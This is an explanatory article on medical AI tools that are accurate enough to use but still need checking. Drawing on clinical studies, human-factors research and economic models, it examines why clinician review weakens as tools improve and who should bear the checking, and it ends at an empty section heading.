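# Medical AI that is useful but not reliable enough to trust fully

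## What the dilemma is and which tools raise it

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to patients. Hospitals and doctors use it to read scans, estimate risks, write up visits and answer clinical questions. Many of these tools are accurate enough to be useful but still make enough mistakes that someone has to check their work, which takes up the time they are supposed to save.

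*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives a routine example. An endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule, or lump, that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and further care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy. If the nodule is in fact cancerous, the patient is diagnosed late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

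Needless work-up is the more common danger here. Fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and according to *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026), most of the malignant ones are tiny, slow-growing tumours that rarely affect how long a patient lives. A few are dangerous, though, and the doctor does not know in advance which ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared some tools of this kind, but according to AACE (2026), the American endocrinologists' association, they are not yet widely used.

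### Three choices and what each costs

A clinic with such a tool can check everything it produces, check little, or do without it.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that a clinician review and approve all AI output before it takes effect, an arrangement called "clinician in the loop". A doctor who examines every nodule as carefully as before and then also considers the AI's assessment gets a second opinion, which may be worth having, but saves no time. Toro-Tobon objects to relying on this safeguard because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

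Doctors who check the AI's output only lightly save time but let some errors reach patients. Few hospitals would adopt this as a policy, but they can drift into it. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a notice from a health-information network, quotes a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, which argues that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce review to "cursory approvals". Over time, doctors who seldom work unaided may also get worse at doing so (deskilling), which would make them worse at checking too.

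Not using the tool avoids its mistakes but allows the mistakes and delays it would have prevented. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report about a cancer that the tool would have caught if it had been installed.

One way to resolve the dilemma is to check only the outputs that are likely to be wrong, but this requires knowing which ones they are. A tool that could detect its uncertain cases could pass them to a person instead of answering, which engineers call abstention or deferral. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write in *First, do NOHARM* that current models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, while developers still expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

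### The kinds of tool and their errors

Much of medical AI is decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician a warning, score, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. Image readers, the most established kind, mark suspicious spots on scans or classify nodules. They can mark healthy tissue or miss tumours, but the doctor can look at the same image again. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, cites a review of over 500 radiology studies with a median diagnostic accuracy of 89.4%. Many of those studies had a high risk of bias or never tested the software on outside data, so the figure is probably too high.

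A risk score is a number or an alert, computed from the patient's record, about something that may be developing, such as sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection. According to AHRQ, if most sepsis cases in the historical data came from intensive care, a model may treat being in intensive care as the warning sign and underrate the danger to a patient on an ordinary ward whose blood pressure is falling. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues' 2025 report on a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, describes a sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before any peer-reviewed evaluation. The alert had high rates of both missed cases and false alarms.

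AI scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and write the visit note. Related tools draft replies to patients' messages. Both use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write documents in ordinary language. An error can be a false sentence that reads well, or a complaint the patient mentioned that is missing from the note. AHRQ cites earlier research in which scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes, though this figure does not distinguish trivial errors from serious ones, such as a wrong dose. For drafted messages, it cites one study that found a 6% rate of invented content and another in which 7.1% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm. Notes are awkward to check because the doctor has to compare them with a conversation that is already over.

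Doctors also put clinical questions directly to LLMs. Wu and colleagues tested this use on 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice, and on 1,000 variants of those cases. Board-certified physicians had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the LLMs' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Clinical products that look up medical sources before they answer had the lowest rates.

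Finally, some systems act without a clinician's review. Angus and colleagues list software that screens autonomously for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. If the software classifies a diseased eye as healthy, no doctor reviews the image that day to catch the error. Many consumer products, such as phone apps that diagnose skin conditions, also work without a clinician's review, and most have no connection to the patient's doctor.

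Whether a medical AI tool is regulated does not depend on how hard its output is to check. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools, most of them in medical imaging, where a doctor can often look at the image again. Toro-Tobon notes that emergency departments' risk scores are often unregulated local products, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product that nobody regulates as a medical device.

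### How many physicians use them

How many physicians use medical AI depends on what counts as use. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The more widely quoted figure of 81%, which O'Reilly (2026) calls a "use rate" in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

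Physicians mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. In the same survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits and billing, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to help with diagnosis. The thyroid case shows the dilemma most clearly, but doctors are more likely to face it when reading text that AI has written.

Newer figures show more use of AI, and more of it for clinical purposes. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports on a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI every day, increasingly for clinical questions. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (Harvard Medical School, October 2026) also describes growing use, based on usage logs from OpenEvidence, an LLM-based reference tool for clinicians.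 Its monthly users, who include nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as physicians, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Users sent about 270 million queries, 51.9% of which concerned clinical decisions.

Clinicians in that study often asked about fields other than their own. *When the answer will be there* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's blog essay on the study, points out that such questions made up 35% of the total in one specialty and as much as 88% in another. People reasonably ask about what they know least, but that is also where they are least able to spot a bad answer. The logs don't show how often this happens, because they include the questions but not whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

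Adoption of imaging AI is usually counted by institution. Angus and colleagues put the share of US health systems that have adopted some type of it at 90%, but that figure doesn't show how many of their radiologists use it on a given day.

### Reliance, trust and two kinds of error

Reliance means acting on a tool's output. Trust is the attitude of counting on someone or something, and philosophers dispute whether a machine is the kind of thing one can properly trust. Reliance can easily exist without trust. A doctor may distrust an AI scribe and sign its notes anyway because the next patient is waiting. Researchers can observe and count reliance, but they mostly have to ask people about trust.

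Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, even when contrary information is in plain view.

How often doctors accept a tool's advice is a poor measure of whether they rely on it well. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations and 95 are right. One doctor accepts those 95 and rejects the 5 wrong ones. Another rejects 5 right ones and accepts the rest, including all 5 wrong ones. Both doctors accept 95% of the recommendations. To tell them apart, a researcher must know the correct answer in each case, which hospital records often do not contain.

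Errors in the advice also come in two forms. An error of commission is recommending or taking an action that should not have been taken, such as a biopsy of a harmless cyst. An error of omission is leaving out an action that was needed, such as a urine culture that would have shown which antibiotic to use. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the models that Wu and colleagues tested. They are harder for a reviewing doctor to catch, because a wrong drug appears on the screen, while the doctor has to think of a missing test unprompted.

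### Why an accurate tool gives mostly false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool detects a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag. A false alarm is a flag on someone without the disease.

Suppose an imaginary tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. It flags 45 of those 50 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 patients without cancer, or 95 people, so about two in three of its 140 flags are false. The table below changes only how common the disease is. The tool stays the same and classifies 90% of patients correctly in every row.

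| Patients with cancer, per 1,000 | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 68% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 92% |

Healthy people so outnumber the sick that a small error rate among them swamps the true finds. The general formula, with *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, is:

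share of flags that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

At 10 cancers per 1,000, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1% for even half the flags to be correct. Only 1 of the 892 unflagged patients in that row has cancer, so a patient who isn't flagged is very unlikely to have it.

The same arithmetic shows why the endocrinologist faces a dilemma. The doctor has already examined the nodule and thinks it is benign, so it is less likely to be cancer than the average nodule. Suppose that 2% of the nodules this doctor calls benign are malignant, and that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Among 1,000 such nodules, the tool flags 18 of the 20 cancers and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 16% of the flagged nodules are cancer. The doctor would be right to override the flag in about five cases out of six. But the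 flag has raised the chance of cancer about eightfold, to a level that few patients would want their doctor to dismiss.

### Compared with what?

A tool's error rate is hard to judge without comparing it to the alternative. For thyroid ultrasound, the natural alternative is a doctor working without AI, who also makes mistakes. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI-assisted thyroid ultrasound, describes unaided performance as highly variable because operators differ in experience and scanning technique. A tool might therefore help a beginner avoid serious mistakes even if it would only slow down an expert.

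Sometimes the alternative to using a medical AI tool is no care, or care that comes months late. In the consultation cases of Wu and colleagues, doing nothing could cause severe harm more often than even the worst model's advice could. A tool can therefore be worse than good care and still be better than what many patients actually get, although this doesn't justify using the worst model where a specialist is readily available.

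The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's warning that rushed care, which is most common where money is short, makes careful oversight of AI difficult. The places with the most to gain from a tool are therefore the least able to supervise it. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools suitable for places with few clinicians. Such a system would have to be safe even when nobody corrects its errors, which is a much higher standard than being useful to a doctor who catches some of them.

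## Why a more reliable tool can be harder to check

Some hospitals rely on a clinician to catch an AI tool's errors. As the tool improves, it makes fewer errors, but the clinician may also catch a smaller share of them. People are bad at noticing rare events and have less reason to look for them. Whether patients benefit overall depends on which effect is larger and on how much more the hospital uses the tool once it seems safe.

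### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers met this problem in process plants and cockpits long before doctors did. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who automates a plant because its operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

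Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators log the readings to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

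Operators also struggle to judge the machine's decisions. Designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only check whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decision should be able to approve it. Bainbridge called checking the computer this way "an impossible task". A doctor reviewing a sepsis score faces a similar problem, because the software may combine more measurements than anyone can weigh at the bedside.

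Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what has been going on, and in manually run plants they came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. AHRQ raises a related concern that doctors who let AI scribes write their notes may recall less about their patients, because people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

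The points about skill and judgement apply more directly to medicine than the half-hour limit does. Draft notes and flagged scans arrive one at a time and each needs a decision. Checking them is unlike watching a silent dial for hours, so the limit has little relevance.

### Attention, trust and rare errors

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as in most clinics. Complacency therefore seems to come more from limited attention than from laziness. People who cannot attend to everything take attention away from whatever has needed it least, and a tool needs less attention as it improves.

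Telling doctors to trust the tool less would help only if they currently trust it too much. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define the goal as trust that matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Too little leads to under-reliance, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

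Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Checking also depends on the resolution and specificity of that trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to particular functions and situations instead of the whole system. A doctor with specific trust, who has learned that an AI scribe gets drug doses wrong, might read every dose in its notes and skim the family history. But doctors learn this from seeing errors, and a very reliable tool makes few.

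Less trusting people can also over-rely on automation. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

The best evidence that rarity itself makes experts miss things comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic,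 so those seven were visible to a radiologist who looked hard enough.

The probable mechanism is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, as this predicts, though the difference could be chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two readings. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real.

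Specific kinds of target are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one particular warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue. Errors by AI tools are probably similar. An AI scribe that gets something wrong in 2% of notes may invert a patient's answer about chest pain in only a few notes out of ten thousand. These studies are of people searching images, and a wrong sentence in a note is a different kind of target, so applying them to the checking of AI is an inference, though a reasonable one.

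### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach patients is:

errors that pass = volume × error rate × (1 − share caught)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses another form of the same relationship. If *r* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, the final accuracy is 1 − *r*(1 − *q*). The table applies this formula to an imaginary hospital that uses AI to draft documents. As the tool improves, the staff catch a smaller share of its errors, and eventually the hospital uses it for more documents.

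| Drafts | Error rate | Share caught | Errors made | Errors that pass | Drafts read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 100 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 20 | 12 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 25% | 50 | about 38 | 400 |

Between the first row and the second, the share of errors caught halves, but fewer errors get through because the tool makes far fewer. In the third row, the chance that a draft contains an uncaught error falls again, from 1.2% to 0.75%. The total number of uncaught errors rises to about 38 only because there are five times as many drafts. Whether that is worse depends on what happened to the other 4,000 documents before. If people wrote them with more errors than this, patients are better off.

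Worse checking can do only limited harm to each draft, because a person who catches nothing lets through only the errors the tool made. With a 2% error rate and no checking at all, 20 errors would get through in 1,000 drafts, the same number as the careful checkers in the first row let through. The breast-screening result also suggests that making errors rarer will seldom, by itself, cause people to miss enough of them to cancel out the improvement. Cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the share missed was only two and a half times as high. A more reliable tool is therefore usually safer per case. The check becomes less valuable, though, because a person now reads 400 drafts to catch one error, as the last column shows.

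In the long run, the volume of AI output may limit checking more than reviewers' attention does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that the supply of AI work grows with computing power while human oversight does not, so the share of output that people can verify falls towards zero. Using a second AI as the checker would remove this bottleneck, but if both systems fail on the same cases, the extra checking adds no real protection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that as long as a person remains accountable, someone has to verify the AI checker too, which still requires a human reviewer with limited time.

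### When checking stops paying

Attention is partly a matter of choice, and checking takes time that a doctor could spend on something else. For a person weighing only costs and benefits, a check is worth making when:

error rate × chance of finding the error × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose that checking a draft takes one minute and has an 80% chance of finding an error if there is one. A missed error is as bad for the checker as losing 60 minutes, perhaps to corrections and an awkward conversation. Checking is worth the checker's time only if the error rate is above 1 / (0.8 × 60), or about 2.1%. But most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient. If the full harm is equivalent to losing 6,000 minutes, checking should continue until the error rate falls to about 0.02%.

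Between those two rates, checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together but not for the person who has to do it. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking 1,000 drafts catches four errors. The checker spends 1,000 minutes to save 240 minutes of their own time, but the work also spares patients and everyone else harm worth 24,000 minutes. At a 5% error rate, saving their own time would be reason enough to check. A tool that improves from there to below 0.02%, where nobody would need to check, has to pass through the range where these interests conflict.

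These numbers are invented, and doctors do not do such calculations between patients. Conscience and fear of being sued also make a missed error worse for the doctor. If the doctor considers it as bad as losing 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.2%, and the zone of conflict shrinks. But if doctors catch only 40% of errors instead of 80% because errors are rare, both thresholds double.

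*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions rather than drafts. In its model, people discount their own chance of being right by the effort of working out the case, then compare the result with the AI's chance of being right. They may therefore accept the AI's answer even when they know they would do better themselves. A doctor who would be right 95% of the time might take advice that is right 93% of the time if thinking the case through takes ten minutes. This kind of over-reliance requires no bias or false belief about the tool, so showing doctors its true error rate would not fix it.

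Rewarding checkers for correct results becomes less effective as the tool improves. Suppose an employer pays *R* for each correct output, and the AI's error rate is *r*. Extra effort changes the result only where the AI was wrong, so its reward is *R* × *r* × the increase in the share of errors caught. To keep effort constant while *r* falls, *R* has to rise in proportion to 1/*r*. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the payment must be 20 times as large. Yin and colleagues, generalising a result by Bastani and Cachon, prove that under any formula based only on observed accuracy, including accuracy on random spot checks, the payment has to grow without limit as errors disappear.

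Their theorem assumes rational workers whose effort the employer cannot see. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes an experiment with professional recruiters whose results fit the prediction that people try less hard with a better AI.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from a related model that an organisation that needs its staff to keep making an effort may do best to invest less in the AI's reliability. In medicine, this would mean knowingly giving patients a worse tool to keep their doctors attentive, which could only make sense where the doctors' contribution is worth more than the accuracy lost.

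Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors in a known fraction of the AI's outputs and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. The employer then sets the reward for checking, however accurate the AI is. Bainbridge had already rejected a similar idea, arguing that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially increase its failure rate. Telling staff about the planted errors might avoid this, but the errors would have to look real, or people would learn to spot only the planted ones. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. Evans and colleagues did this for mammograms by attaching fictitious names and records to old images, and thought the method could become a routine audit.

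An employer could also reward checking. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), paying workers for verification that the employer can observe makes more of them verify, and shrinks the range of cases in which using AI lowers quality. But careful checking is difficult to observe. A hospital can record that a doctor opened a note and scrolled to the end, but that doesn't show whether the doctor paid attention to what it said.

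None of these schemes gives reviewers more time. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that even fully motivated reviewers have limited capacity. At one minute each, reviewing 600 drafts takes ten hours.

### How long it takes to show that a tool is reliable

If a tool were reliable enough, a hospital could stop checking it. Proving this takes a surprisingly large number of cases. Suppose staff examine *n* outputs and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a tool that errs occasionally can have a lucky run. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which a run this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

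(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

For small error rates the solution is close to *r* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean outputs in a row. A doctor who reviews 20 a day would need 150 working days, and so cannot tell a very good tool from a merely good one by personal experience. Lee and See's ideal is trust that tracks capability, but doctors cannot reach it through experience alone once a tool is reliable enough that they would consider no longer checking it.

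The test is also hard to pass. A tool whose true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only about a 22% chance of producing 3,000 outputs without an error. A test that allows an occasional error requires more cases.

An output is clean only if it really contains no error. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, then finding nothing in 3,000 outputs is compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 400. Those reviews are too weak to justify ending the hospital's checks. The hospital needs a smaller number of thorough reviews, preferably by people who work out the answer before they see the AI's.

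The rule also assumes that the sample resembles future patients. If 5% of the 3,000 patients belong to some group, such as children, the sample includes only 150 of them, and the limit for that group is 2%. The rule assumes, too, that the tool stays the same. After an update, the old record is still some evidence to the extent that the new version resembles the old one, but the statistical guarantee no longer holds and the count starts again. If a developer updates a model every few months, a small clinic may never finish counting. Hospitals that pool their results can finish sooner, provided they use the same version on similar patients.

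### Dividing cases between people and AI

In the arrangements discussed so far, the person checks everything or nothing. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether it is better to divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone and people decide the rest.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) divides decisions between AI and people based on how often people are right when they see the AI's estimate. In an illustrative example, suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 95%. If its estimates are accurate, following it gives the right answer 95% of the time. If people who see the estimate are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide alone. When the AI's estimate is 55%, following it gives the right answer only 55% of the time, so a person who is right 70% of the time should decide. Measuring human accuracy across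 the whole range of estimates shows which cases to leave to the AI and which to give to a person.

They tested this in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. They first measured accuracy at each level of AI confidence, then tried five designs. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five. The best design let the AI decide when its estimate was close to 0 or 100% and gave people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work.

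Participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, as the theory of complacency suggests, but the effect on accuracy was small. Their larger mistake was to follow the AI too little, mainly because they overrated their own information. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment, with a better one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

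Applying this to medicine requires several assumptions. The AI's estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the cases it rates at 95% are positive. If they aren't, the AI will make confident mistakes that nobody reviews. Wu and colleagues think current medical LLMs cannot reliably signal uncertainty, which would be a serious obstacle. The method also assumes that a person's accuracy on cases with a given estimate doesn't depend on which other cases the AI keeps. But a radiologist who sees only difficult scans may tire, or gradually lose the sense of what a normal one looks like. The basic version also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues say the approach extends to other objectives, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

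*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a more pessimistic result about rules that combine a person's probability estimate with an AI's, when both are calibrated and nothing else is known about how they are related. Any rule that can never do worse than the weaker of the two must in effect always follow the same one, even when the other is highly confident. This is consistent with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, because a rule can work well in one situation where researchers have measured how people perform without being guaranteed to work in every situation. But a hospital cannot assume that a ready-made rule for combining doctor and AI is safe.

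Doctors may not know how much they and the AI rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a physician who combines their own knowledge with a signal from an AI, and examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. In the thyroid example, the AI's flag raised the estimated chance of cancer about eightfold, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to the doctor's. If both were reacting to the same bright speck on the ultrasound, the flag would raise the estimate much less. Two readers who share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer and both become more confident in it.

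### When a reliable tool stays easy to check

The case against checking depends on errors being hard to see and checks being slow. If a check takes five seconds instead of a minute, the checker in the earlier example has a reason to continue until the error rate falls below about 0.17%, and most of the zone of conflict disappears. A scribe that links each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording when the patient said it could bring some checks closer to five seconds. The links would not help if the scribe left out one of the patient's complaints, because there would be no sentence to link.

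Obvious errors are also an exception to this problem. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, collaboration can still be safe if one party follows the other except when it can identify an obvious case. A pharmacist can reject a tenfold overdose without judging precisely how reliable the software is or working through every prescription from the beginning. According to NASA slides on automation, more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. The slides propose reducing those problems by letting people see what the system is doing.

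Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but plant controllers often compensated for a developing fault so smoothly that operators didn't notice it until it was out of control. AI-written text has a similar weakness, since a false sentence about a patient reads as fluently as a true one. A more accurate tool writes fewer false sentences, but the remaining ones are no easier to find.

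## Arguments about who should do the checking

A doctor who can neither follow a tool's reasoning nor learn its error rate from experience needs another reason to act on its output. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be, while doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about who should look for the errors.

### Whether a good record is enough

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. One of his examples is a burglar who plans a break-in around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her but doesn't trust her, whereas a man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. On the theories of trust that Hatherley reviews, the difference is that the doctor cares about the patient's interests or has an obligation to the patient. Software has no motives and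 cannot bear obligations. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, blaming the software makes no sense, so people look to its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician.

Hatherley thinks this would matter little if AI remained an instrument like a thermometer, because patients would still trust the doctor who reads it. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it. Patients would then depend on a machine instead of a person.

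Others think accuracy is what matters. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley quotes, holds that a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern" for anyone who wants people to trust it. London notes that medicine has long used treatments that nobody understood well. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

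Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism. Ganapini (2021) explains in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that, on this view, people may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can inspect how it works. Starke and Ienca list the four kinds of evidence that count in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*: verification and validation of the software, tests of its robustness, its history of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge.

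Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that doctors should simply do what a reliable tool recommends. Ganapini distinguishes believing an output from treating it as a sufficient reason to act, and notes that acting may require stronger evidence when more is at stake. Acting can also require weaker evidence than believing. In the thyroid example, a patient flagged by the AI had a 16% chance of cancer, which is far too low to justify believing that the patient has cancer but may be high enough to justify a biopsy. A 95% chance would justify the belief, but perhaps not surgery on a frail patient whose tumour is growing slowly. Someone still has to weigh the consequences for the particular patient.

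The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Hatherley accepts that AI can be reliable, and Durán and Jongsma want people to stay involved in decisions. Starke and Ienca define trust in medical AI as giving a system discretion over a medical task after assessing it. They warn that people can trust a good system for a bad reason, such as convenience. The patient may do as well in that case, but someone who trusts systems for such reasons would trust a bad one too.

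A doctor cannot collect most of this evidence alone, since proving a low error rate can take thousands of cases. Starke and Ienca accept that people who cannot assess a system themselves may rely on a regulator's approval if that approval is based on suitable randomised trials. The argument from a good record therefore works only if an institution keeps the record and checks that it still applies to the current version of the system.

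### When the doctor and the AI disagree

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should "treat it as an expert" and adopt its verdicts. But a doctor who always adopts the AI's verdict never corrects its mistakes, so the doctor's review would be pointless.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, they are both right in 72 and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the AI is right in 18 of those. A doctor who always defers to the AI gets 90 cases right, compared with 80 for a doctor who never does.

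To do better than the AI alone, the doctor has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (about 69%) correctly. Settling 80% correctly would bring the total correct to about 93. Looking at the same scan again may not be enough. It helps to know something the AI didn't, such as the result of an earlier biopsy or that the probe was badly angled. Even then, the doctor has no warning about the two cases where both are wrong.

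A doctor who worries more about missing a cancer than about an unnecessary biopsy might act whenever either the doctor or the AI suspects cancer. This would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms.

### A clinician reviews every output

Clinician review is meant to let hospitals adopt useful tools before they are reliable enough to work alone. The case for it is that a doctor can learn things that are not in the record by examining the patient and asking questions. The doctor can also consider what the patient wants and, unlike software on Hatherley's account, can be held responsible. Review can begin the day a hospital installs a tool, needs no monitoring department, and may catch kinds of error that nobody predicted.

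Checking by doctors works only if they can recognise the AI's errors. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, Nicholson Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to detect features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor reading one X-ray might notice a wrong answer but would struggle to find out why it was wrong. Price adds that clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even with tools designed to reveal the flaws.

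### Hospitals and developers take on more of the work

Critics of clinician review argue that it makes doctors responsible for errors they are poorly placed to find. Toro-Tobon objects that it makes clinicians the final guarantors of a system's safety and shifts responsibility away from its developers. An article in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarises a similar argument by Christopher Myers and two co-authors, who call the burden on physicians "almost superhuman" because doctors are expected to use AI to avoid mistakes and also to know when the AI is mistaken. The article cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for bad outcomes involving AI.

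Myers and his co-authors want health care organisations to help doctors judge when to follow a tool. The organisations would give doctors checklists for evaluating the tool's output, track patients' outcomes, and tell doctors where the tool does well or badly. Doctors could also practise on simulated cases, where their mistakes wouldn't harm patients.

The best argument for having organisations do the checking is that they see more cases. Suppose a tool is wrong for 1% of patients overall but for 10% of those with a particular condition. A doctor who sees five such patients a year would meet one of these errors about every two years and could easily think it was bad luck. A hospital network that sees 1,000 would have about 100 errors where it expected 10. It would notice the problem if it recorded outcomes and compared groups of patients.

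But monitoring finds a pattern of mistakes only after the tool has made them on real patients, so it cannot replace checking each case. It also takes expertise and staff. Price points out that small or poorly funded hospitals often lack these and rely on their clinicians to do the checking instead. Checklists can even add to the work the doctor was supposed to be relieved of.

Some critics of relying on clinicians would still leave the checking with them. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) consider human vigilance unreliable but propose design strategies to make it more effective. Hospitals can use these strategies and also monitor the tool themselves.

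### The AI handles some tasks alone

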